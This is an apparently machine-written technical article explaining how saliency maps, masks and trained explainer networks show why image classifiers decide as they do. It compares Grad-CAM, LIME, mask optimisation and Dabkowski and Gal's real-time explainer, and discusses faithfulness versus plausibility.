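# Visual explanations of image classifiers from trained explanation models

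## What it means to explain a classifier with a second model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its decision. The network computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called features. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the right label usually scores highest. Neither the arithmetic nor the training produces a reason for the decision. One way to get a reason is to train a second model, called the explainer, whose output a person can look at or read. This output is called the visual explanation.

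*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a classifier that sorts photographs into 200 North American bird species and gets 84% of them right. Its second-to-last layer reduces each photograph to 8,192 features, and the last layer turns those into a score for each species. When the classifier correctly identifies a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird with a long white neck and a red eye, it outputs only the label "western grebe".

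In a sense, a complete explanation already exists, since one could print every weight and every feature the network computed for this photograph. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, acknowledge that such a printout comes directly from the decision process, but add that nobody could understand it for all but trivial problems. An explainer therefore has to leave out almost everything. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, accept as an explanation any information that helps a user understand, and pass on to others, why the model decides as it does. Most problems with explainers arise from choosing what to include, because it is easier to produce a selection that pleases users than one that accurately reflects the model's decision.

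### What goes in and what comes out

An explainer given only the photograph can describe a bird, but the description has no link to the classifier's decision. Hendricks and colleagues therefore also gave their sentence-writing explainer the predicted label, which strongly influenced what it wrote. When they supplied the label "painted bunting" with a photograph of a cliff swallow, the sentence included colours that were not in the picture.

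Using the classifier's internal features links the explainer more closely to the classifier, and the 2016 explainer used those too. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) explain a classifier of image-text pairs, such as memes, with a small language model that receives only the classifier's features, not the raw input. When they trained the language model on the raw input, its sentences matched the classifier's behaviour poorly.

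An explainer can also use the scores the classifier gives to altered copies of the photograph. For example, covering the bird's head and running the classifier again shows how far the score for "western grebe" falls. An explainer may use these copies only during training. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to output a mask, which sets how much of each pixel stays, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The classifier is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the network trains. It runs on whatever the mask leaves visible, and the training favours small masks that preserve both the label and the classifier's intermediate features.

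For the grebe, a mask might keep the head and neck and blank the rest. A saliency map removes nothing and instead scores each region by how much it mattered to the decision. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an explainer that produces this kind of map with a trainable decoder on top of a frozen general-purpose vision network. Neither masks nor saliency maps show how the classifier combines the evidence. A bright patch over the grebe's head, for example, doesn't show whether the eye or the beak mattered.

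A sentence or a short list of visible concepts can name a feature such as the eye, and the list can also include a rule for combining its concepts. *AtomEx* (2026) explains a frozen classifier with a points card. Each of a few recurring image components earns a whole number of points if it covers enough of the picture, and the image passes if the total reaches a set score. On twenty classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the cards agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time on a balanced measure. Of the 60 cards, 58 used four to six components.

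The remaining form of output is another picture, called a counterfactual image. For the grebe, it would show the smallest change that makes the classifier return "Laysan albatross". *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gives the simplest example, a 3 redrawn until a digit classifier labels it 8.

### Three ways to couple the two models

Often the classifier already exists, and may have been extensively validated, so the explainer has to work with it unchanged. An explanation of a finished classifier is called a post-hoc explanation. Some post-hoc methods need no trained explainer, but they can be slow. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) note in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* that SHAP, a widely used method that estimates each region's average contribution to a prediction, typically runs the classifier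 hundreds of times per image. An amortised explainer is instead trained once over many images, and can then explain a new one in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). That training can still take a lot of computation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues train about 450 million parameters, and have to repeat the training for every new pairing of dataset and classifier.

In joint training, the classifier and the explainer learn at the same time and adapt to each other. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask generator together with a classifier that receives both the full image and a copy with the masked regions replaced by noise. They report accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks. They also had to add a penalty to keep the masks sparse. Showing more of the image can only help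 the classification score, so a mask trained on that objective alone would probably keep the whole image.

The two models can also merge into one network with two outputs. Yoshikawa and colleagues use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and computes a list of features for each patch and one for the image as a whole. The same final layer turns the whole-image features into class scores and each patch's features into that patch's contribution to every class. Their training objective is a weighted sum:

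total loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

Setting α to 1 gives a plain classifier, setting it to 0 gives an amortised explainer that cannot classify, and values in between give a network that classifies and explains in one pass. The explanation loss requires human annotations or the output of a slower method such as SHAP for comparison, and producing these takes the most labour or computation.

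| Coupling | What it costs | Does it change the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer added to a frozen classifier | Training a separate model, and training it again for each new classifier | No. Weights and predictions stay as they were |
| Explainer trained jointly with the classifier | More computing, a harder optimisation with several losses to balance, and in some designs human-written explanations | Yes. The result is a new classifier whose accuracy needs a fresh check |
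| One network with two outputs | Reference explanations, or many extra forward passes during training; little at use | Yes. The same weights serve both outputs |

Authors use these labels loosely. Ras and colleagues classify the 2016 bird model as joint training, although Hendricks and colleagues took its image features from a classifier that was already trained. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) used one design both to answer questions about images and to recognise activities. They sometimes froze the question-answering part and sometimes adjusted it, but they trained the whole activity model together. If training the explanation model changes the classifier's weights, the explanations describe the new classifier. A hospital that has already approved a classifier therefore learns nothing certain about it from a jointly trained successor, even if the two are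 similarly accurate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Much earlier work had conflated the two. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to image classifiers.

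Suppose that nearly every grebe in the training photographs sat on open water, and that the classifier now scores "western grebe" mainly on the water. One explainer returns a sentence about the bird's white neck and red eye. Any birdwatcher would find that plausible, but it is unfaithful to how this classifier works. Another explainer returns a mask that hides the bird and keeps the ripples. This mask is faithful to the classifier, even though it looks like a mistake.

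Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted clothing onto photographic backgrounds and made the type of background match the clothing label in up to 95% of training images. The stronger the match, the more a standard network relied on the background. They then trained networks with an added penalty that pushed their saliency maps onto the clothing. Across their shortcut experiments, penalties of this kind raised the share of the map that fell on the object by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on images showing only the clothing raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less. The images are synthetic and the shortcuts were planted, so the effect sizes may not transfer to real photographs, but the results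 show that a better-looking map does not prove that the classifier behaves better.

If an explainer gives "water" as the reason for "ship", or for "grebe", a user cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the classifier or the explainer is at fault. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that water in pictures of ships is typical of the irrelevant concepts in its explanations, and treats such concepts as correlated with the decision without causing it. If the fault is in the classifier, the odd explanation is valuable. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong as a general rule, since an explainer that outputs noise also gives implausible explanations.

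People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation is an approximation that discards information, so on some inputs it will differ from the model's actual reasoning. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful an explainer is, and on which images. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same caution to models with built-in explanations, whose faithfulness also needs testing.

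### Introspection and justification

Explanations also differ in purpose. Hendricks and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it describes how the model reached its output, and their example is "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the label, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose to build justifications because they thought people who don't know computer vision would get more from them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes much the same distinction, saying that a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

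Introspection and justification are aims that an explainer can miss, so introspective explanations are not always faithful, and justifications are not always merely plausible. Many researchers took attention maps, which record how heavily a network weights each part of its input, as a direct view of the decision until later studies cast doubt on that. A justification can also be faithful by chance, if the classifier happens to rely on the feature it cites, such as the red eye.

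Park and colleagues showed that a model can use different parts of a picture to answer a question and to justify its answer in writing. Their model computes a separate attention map for each step. When asked what a person in a photograph is doing, it correctly answers "skiing" with the first map concentrated on the skis and legs, while the second map covers other evidence that the justification mentions.

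One response is to tie the steps together. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write sentences explaining a driving network's behaviour, and pushed its attention towards the regions the driving network weighted. This generally brought the sentences closer to those human annotators had written about the same videos. The result is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they match the network's reasons, because the annotators described what a driver was doing and why without access to those reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no true record of the network's reasons exists to train on or score against.

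### Questions to settle before building

"Why is this a grebe?" can mean several things. Hendricks and colleagues give, as a contrast, the caption "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which is true of the grebe photograph but would fit a Laysan albatross just as well. Explaining why the classifier chose grebe rather than albatross requires a feature that distinguishes the two, such as the red eye. A builder also has to choose between explaining the classification of one photograph and explaining how the classifier treats grebes in general, which Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe as local and global explanation. The explainer has to account for the label the classifier gave even when it is wrong, since people often ask about wrong labels.

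*Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) assigns justifications from a second network to end users, and introspective explanations to practitioners who debug the model. This is a sensible default. A birdwatcher can use "red eye" but not "filter 2", while a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the background needs the mask that includes the ripples.

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its intended use. When a service robot's behaviour puzzles its owner, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better to give an explanation the owner will accept than the true one, provided it fits what the robot does. For accident investigation or legal compliance, they want an explanation drawn from the decision process itself. But an explanation can be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a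 defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Sheh and Monteath concede that the end user may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, so the builder must state which kind the system produces.

The builder should also decide how to measure success before training starts. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the most successful method could change depending on whether they chose training settings by robustness, plausibility or fidelity (their word for faithfulness).

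## Earlier ways to show why a network decided as it did

Programs that explain their own decisions are older than deep networks. Hendricks and colleagues list systems that explained medical diagnoses, robot movements and actions in simulators. Some used rules written by experts, so an explanation could list the rules that applied. Others filled in a sentence template. Neither approach carries over to a deep network, because its decisions depend on weights set by training, not on written rules that an explanation could list.

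Researchers who classify species also use attributes, visible properties such as a red eye or a white neck that annotators record for each class. Experts have to compile the list of attributes and revise it whenever someone adds a class. The list also describes the species, not how the network classifies it, although it reads like an explanation. The list for grebes would be the same even if the network recognised them by the water around them. Image captions have a similar fault, since most caption models receive only the image, not the classifier's label.

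Around 2013, researchers began measuring how the network's scores respond to changes in the picture, without training a second network to explain them.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A backward pass, which works through the layers in reverse order, computes this rate for every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these rates into a saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is w·I + b. There, the size of each weight in w shows how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

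S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour values. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues combined the maps with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They missed the object in 46.4% of images when allowed five guesses. The winner, which was trained on images with the boxes marked, missed it in 29.9%.

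Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that the argument fails even for the linear classifier it starts from. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w for every image, so photographs of a grebe and an empty lake would get the same map. In a deep network the gradient varies with the image, but Fong and Vedaldi think a milder form of the problem explains why gradient maps are diffuse, with strong responses where the picture shows nothing relevant. Pixel-level gradient maps also barely distinguish between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same.

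Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made that last observation in *Grad-CAM* and addressed it by taking the gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. They worked with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer responds to large patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserves their positions, which the layers after it lose.

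Grad-CAM first runs the classifier forward to get the channels A¹, A², … and the score y for the chosen class. A backward pass, which can stop at the last convolutional layer, then gives the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every channel. The weight of channel k is the average of its gradients over its Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ, summed over the cells

The map is the positive part of the weighted sum of the channels:

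map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because the cells with those values probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class.

Suppose the layer has only two channels of 2×2 cells. With a semicolon between rows, the first is [4, 0; 2, 0] and the second is [0, 4; 4, 0]. Let the gradients of the first channel be [0.2, 0.4; 0.8, 0.6], which average 0.5, and let every gradient of the second be −0.25. Then:

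0.5 × [4, 0; 2, 0] = [2, 0; 1, 0]

−0.25 × [0, 4; 4, 0] = [0, −1; −1, 0]

sum = [2, −1; 0, 0], so map = [2, 0; 0, 0]

If the grebe's head fills the top-left quarter of the photograph, the map shows only the head. Unlike the bottom-right quarter, the bottom-left quarter is blank because both channels are active there and their contributions cancel out. A Grad-CAM map can therefore be blank even where the network detected something.

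Averaging the gradients also discards information about where in the channel they were large. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it in a study of breast MRI. In the example, this method gives [0.8, 0; 0.6, 0] after removing negatives, so the bottom-left quarter counts for nearly as much as the head. The two methods therefore produce quite different pictures from the same network, image and gradients.

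Grad-CAM became popular partly because it works on an ordinary network without changes. Its predecessor, CAM, required a particular final layer. Adding that layer to VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and retraining the network raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM's maps also located objects better than pixel gradients did (56.5% error against 61.1%, with one guess), but they are coarse. For VGG-16, the map has 14×14 cells stretched over the photograph, enough to find a bird but not to separate its eye from its beak. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by a pixel-level gradient map to recover some detail.

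Grad-CAM also can't show why a network predicted "grebe" rather than "albatross". Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, adapted it to do this. They send a loss backwards through the network instead of the class score, and this loss measures the change needed for the network to predict the other class. For a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the body, while the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. The contrast has to be sensible. When they contrasted a bull mastiff with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes, most of the maps were the same and showed the dog's face.

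### Hiding parts of the image

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but a user usually wants to know what would happen if, say, a grebe's red eye weren't there at all. The direct way to find out is to cover it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of the input and recorded how the classifier's output changed. But covering one patch at a time can miss features that matter. If either the eye or the beak is enough for the classifier to answer "grebe", covering just one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant.

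LIME hides many parts in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. For an image, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies, greys out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's score f from which superpixels are visible:

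minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists its superpixels as 1 if visible and 0 if grey, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The model is sparse, so only a limited number of superpixels, such as ten, can have nonzero weights. A weight of 0.4 on the superpixel containing the grebe's head means showing the head adds 0.4 to the predicted score.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Google's Inception network with a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explained each label separately by showing the superpixels that supported it and greying out the rest. The evidence for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. They argue that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier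 even though its top label is wrong, because it shows that the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. This argument relies on the explanation's plausibility, and it carries weight only if the linear model fits the classifier well near this picture.

LIME at least provides a way to measure how well g fits f, by comparing their outputs on the altered copies. Sometimes no good fit exists, because a linear model can only add contributions. It could give weight to both the eye and the beak but could not express that either one alone is enough. Superpixels also limit what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", whose decisions no set of visible patches can explain.

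Fong and Vedaldi dropped the linear model and the superpixels, and searched directly for a mask. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse. With m for the mask and x(m) for the image after applying it, the objective is:

minimise λ × (total amount deleted) + score of the class on x(m)

The number λ sets how heavily the size of the deletion counts. In the opposite "preservation game", the aim is to keep as little of the image as possible while the score stays high. In both games, the procedure freezes the classifier and adjusts the mask by gradient descent over 300 steps, each with a forward and backward pass. Anyone can check the result by applying the mask and reading the new score. Fong and Vedaldi used this check on a rival method's map, which highlighted a truck's back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

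But a search with so few constraints can also produce misleading masks. Neural networks respond strongly to some patterns that never occur in photographs, and an optimiser that only has to lower the score will produce them. In one case, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup instead of removing the cup. Fong and Vedaldi countered this by shifting the image slightly at random, penalising abrupt changes in the mask, and optimising a small 28×28 mask that they then enlarged and blurred. These changes made the masks more trustworthy but less sharp.

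Every method that hides parts of an image, including LIME with its grey patches, has to replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement can also affect the classifier's score. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of filling a hole with plain green, which may resemble grass enough to raise the score for "giraffe". Blurring the region avoids this but leaves much of the content of a seashore or a mountain range intact.

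### How these methods do on vision transformers

All of this work was on convolutional networks or on classifiers in general. Vision transformers have since become the dominant design, and they have no channels of the kind Grad-CAM needs. To apply Grad-CAM to them, people set aside the class token (the list of features for the whole image), put the patches back in their grid, and treat each feature as a channel.

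*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks. Most didn't fully describe how they had adapted the method. This matters because the features can be taken from several places in each layer, such as before the patches exchange information, afterward, or from the exchange weights themselves, and the choice changes what the map means. Patches exchange information in every layer, so by a late layer the features stored for the patch with the grebe's head may also describe the water. A bright cell over the head could then reflect evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

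In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to other kinds of network. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ led on most networks when the test was whether the map pointed inside a box around the object, but most of that lead disappeared when the test used the object's exact outline. Small changes to the input also tended to disturb these maps on transformers in which every patch exchanges information with every other.

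Transformers do offer a source of maps that convolutional networks lack. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, and the weights that the class token gives to the patches form a map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that such raw attention is only a partial view of how information flows, and is not necessarily the same as importance. Attention rollout tries to cover the whole flow by multiplying the weights through the layers:

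R_L = ½ (A_L + I) × R_(L−1)

A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's heads (its separate sets of attention weights). I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each patch's features that skips the mixing. The recursion starts from R₀ = I, and the class token's row of the last matrix is the map. The formula doesn't depend on the class, so the map is the same for "grebe" and "albatross". Nishankar and colleagues found rollout stable but poor at locating objects, and they could apply it to only one of their seven transformer variants because the others lack the attention matrix it requires.

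Plain rollout also did poorly in a test of faithfulness. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and scored each method by the difference in how well the class probability held up between the two runs. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers by fixed rules, scored 0.34. Two methods that combine attention with class information did better, at 0.37 and 0.38.

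In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that attention is still useful if it is filtered. They keep the attention heads separate, discard every value that isn't well above its head's average, and in one version weight the attention by class gradients. On 5,000 ImageNet images, that version ranked second to AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation built for transformers. They also count agreement with human gaze in a method's favour, though this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

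Optimising a mask for each image has aged better than the other early ideas. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, is a preservation game that runs on transformers and convolutional networks alike:

loss = squared change in the chosen output + λ × α

The chosen output can be the probability of a class or a set of internal features. The optimisation adjusts the mask together with a budget α, which controls how much of the image may remain visible. SEAMS replaces pixels outside the mask with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image, using new distortions at every step. It also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image before passing it to the classifier. A mask that works only through some fine artificial pattern is unlikely to keep working after these changes, so SEAMS can optimise at full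 resolution.

Trędowicz and colleagues then kept only the top 10% of pixels from each method's map and filled in the rest from the surroundings. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with SEAMS. It was 56.4% with *DAVE* (2026), a gradient method built for transformers, and 23.7% with Extremal Perturbations, a 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's masks. The comparison favours SEAMS somewhat, because SEAMS optimises for preserving the output with few pixels. But it also led when they removed pixels gradually, from least to most relevant, scoring 68.1 against 61.9 for *DAVE*.

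A SEAMS mask shows a part of the image that is enough for the classifier's decision, and it may leave out other parts the classifier used. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, it may keep one strawberry and drop the others, although the classifier responds to all of them. The masks depend heavily on the network. Two runs on the same small transformer gave masks whose shared area was, on average, 62% of their combined area. For masks from that transformer and a convolutional network of similar size, the figure was 13%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. They also caution that a mask is sufficient only together with the material that fills the rest of the image.

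### Why people began to train explainers

The methods differ enormously in how often they have to run the classifier.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Reported time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | Not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | 0.03 s |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | 0.01 s |
| LIME | About 5,000 | 0 | About 10 minutes |
| Mask by Fong and Vedaldi | 300 | 300 | Not reported |
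| SEAMS, 500 steps | 6,000 | 6,000 | 49.4 s |
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 600 | 600 | 4.9 s |

The times come from different machines and years (LIME's is from 2016), so the number of passes is a better basis for comparison. Ayyar and colleagues note that a backward pass in a transformer takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. The short version of SEAMS performs nearly as well as the long one. In a trial on 100 images, it scored higher on the 10% test (79.6% against 73.1%), because longer optimisation makes the mask too sparse to rank enough pixels.

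The most obvious reason to train an explainer was speed. Dabkowski and Gal wanted saliency maps in real time, including for video, which rules out hundreds of passes per frame. Their trained network processes more than a hundred images per second and doesn't need the classifier after training. At that rate, a million images take under three hours, compared with 57 days at 4.9 seconds per image. Someone with only a dozen images to examine doesn't need to train an explainer.

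Another reason to train an explanation model was that earlier explanations were coarse. Grad-CAM's maps have a few hundred cells, LIME can't divide a superpixel, and early mask-optimisation methods deliberately blurred their masks. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) wanted masks with sharp boundaries and a separate mask for each class, so they trained a network to produce all of them in one pass.

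The fast methods also have no objective that enforces faithfulness. Gradient, Grad-CAM and attention maps each come from a fixed formula, which includes no penalty for misrepresenting the classifier. Stalder and colleagues point to tests in which some maps of this kind hardly depended on the labels the classifier had learned, or even on its weights. LIME and mask optimisation do have an objective, since they compare the explanation with the classifier's response to altered images. However, they have to solve it again for every image, whereas training an explainer solves it once over many images.

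Dabkowski and Gal expected that training a network to produce masks would make the masks better as well as faster to produce. A mask optimised for one image can exploit the quirks of that image. It is harder for a network to learn a separate trick for each of 250,000 training images. They concede that the network could in theory still learn masks that fool the classifier.

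## Training an explainer for a finished classifier

There is no collection of correct masks for an explainer to copy, so the training signal has to come from the frozen classifier. The procedure masks an image, runs the classifier on the result, and adjusts the explainer according to the score. This requires deciding beforehand how a good mask should affect the score. Dabkowski and Gal defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

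These regions can look very different. For a photograph of seals, per-image optimisation found a sufficient region that showed only one seal, including parts of its face and whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for seals. Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that would do well on both definitions.

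### A loss with four terms

Let X be the image, M the mask, and A a replacement image that fills whatever the mask hides. Each mask gives two test images:

kept = M × X + (1 − M) × A

rest = (1 − M) × X + M × A

If f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, the explainer's training minimises:

loss = λ₁ × roughness of M + λ₂ × average of M − log f(kept) + λ₃ × f(rest)^λ₄

The roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so this term favours smooth masks. The average of M is the area the mask keeps. The third term is small when the classifier gives the class a high probability in the kept region (0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 2.3 at 0.1). The last term penalises any probability the classifier gives the class in the rest of the image. Because of its exponent, 0.3 on ImageNet, lowering an already low probability still reduces the term substantially.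 Reducing the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the term from 0.50 to 0.13 before weighting, although the probability itself falls by only 0.1.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared objectives for training an explainer against a fixed classifier. When the loss used only the region kept by the mask, or only the rest of the image, the masks failed to locate the object in 40% to 41% of images. When the loss used both, they failed in 35.7%.

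### Evidence that masking adds

Masking should remove evidence, but the replacement can also add some, like the green fill that resembles grass. The mask itself can add evidence too. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Such a mask has a very low f(rest) but doesn't explain the classification.

The main remedy is to draw a new replacement, A, at random each time an image is masked during training. Half the time A is a heavily blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise added. A mask that exploits one replacement will probably fail with the next. The roughness term also discourages fine patterns, and the explainer produces its mask at a quarter of the image's resolution before enlarging it.

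Phang and colleagues tried two networks that fill the hidden region with plausible content. For a fixed classifier, localisation error rose from 36.1% without a fill to over 39% with either network, though one of them improved a score based on the classifier's response to a crop. Since the realistic fills did not help consistently, a simple random fill is a reasonable starting point.

### Making the explainer use the label

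The explainer receives the image and the label to explain. Its first part is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Dabkowski and Gal froze this part and trained the layers after it. These layers compare the features at each location with a learned code for the label, suppress locations that don't match, then use finer features to sharpen the outline.

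When the label was always correct, the explainer learned to ignore it and mask the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a fake label 30% of the time and applied only the area term of the loss in those cases. The explainer could reduce that term only by returning an empty mask, so it had to use the label. After training, it returned an empty mask when given the label "Irish setter" and a picture with no Irish setter in it.

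The drawback of this fix is that the loss for a fake label does not involve the classifier. If the classifier mistakes an empty lake for a grebe, training still pushes the explainer towards an empty mask for "grebe". The user would then get no explanation for the kind of error that most needs one.

### Results and the crop score

Dabkowski and Gal drew the tightest box around each mask and counted it as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box exceeded half of their combined area. The explainer for a ResNet-50 classifier failed on 36.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 34.3% for a supervised system trained on human-drawn boxes. A centred box covering half of each image failed on 46.3%, so part of the explainer's success comes from how people frame photographs. The explainer was also given the correct label, which an ordinary user often lacks.

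They also introduced a score that involves the classifier. It crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop to the classifier's input size, and computes:

score = log(area) − log(probability)

The area is a fraction of the whole image, and the probability is the classifier's output for the chosen class on the crop. Lower scores are better. Suppose the box around a grebe covers 20% of the photograph and the classifier's probability for the crop is 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is −1.61 + 0.22 = −1.39. A tighter box covering 10%, on which the probability falls to 0.3, scores −2.30 + 1.20 = −1.10, which is worse. Areas below 5% count as 5%, so boxes smaller than that gain no further advantage from their size. Cropping also avoids the fill problem, since no hidden pixels have to be replaced.

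For GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier, the explainer averaged 0.318, compared with 0.451 for the input gradient, 0.645 for the central box and 0.284 for the human-drawn boxes. The people who drew those boxes knew nothing about GoogLeNet, so a good crop score doesn't prove that a mask reflects what the classifier used.

### Do the masks explain the classifier or find the object?

Dabkowski and Gal trained separate explainers for three classifiers. The explainers for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 produced very similar masks, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. These two classifiers may rely on the same evidence, having learned from the same photographs. The masks may also be similar because both explainers contain the same ImageNet-trained network, which already encodes most of the information needed to find a labelled object. An explainer built this way could do well by locating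 the object, even if its masks reflect little of how the classifier recognises it.

There is some evidence on the other side. The masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were larger, with an error of 39.8%. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet needs more context to recognise an object. They also trained an explainer without any pre-training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and got masks that people could easily interpret, so pre-training isn't necessary. This doesn't settle the matter, because an explainer without pre-training can also learn to find objects from the labels and the loss.

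In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained an explainer that was not tied to any single classifier. During training they kept updating the classifier on masked images, stored earlier versions of it, and required the masks to hide the object from a randomly chosen version. The resulting explainer had a localisation error of 36.1%, slightly better than Dabkowski and Gal's, and didn't need the label. It also worked on unfamiliar objects. After training on 800 ImageNet classes, its error was 37% to 38% on those classes and 38% to 40% on the other 200. An explainer can therefore outline objects accurately without explaining any particular classifier, so low localisation error cannot show that it explains one.

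Żołna and colleagues also trained the same explainer against one fixed classifier, without a roughness term or random fills. Its error was 53.5%, worse than the central box's. The masks fooled classifiers without hiding the object, as an easy check worth copying showed. When an automatic retouching method filled the supposedly removed regions from the pixels around them, the classifiers recognised many of the objects again.

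One proposed thought experiment would test faithfulness better than localisation does. Every picture consists of two identical copies side by side, and two equally accurate classifiers each use only one copy, the first the left and the second the right. A faithful explainer should mark the left half for the first classifier and the right half for the second. An explainer that merely finds objects would mark both halves, or the same half for both classifiers. A builder can approximate this test by training two classifiers with different planted shortcuts and checking whether the explainer's masks for them differ.

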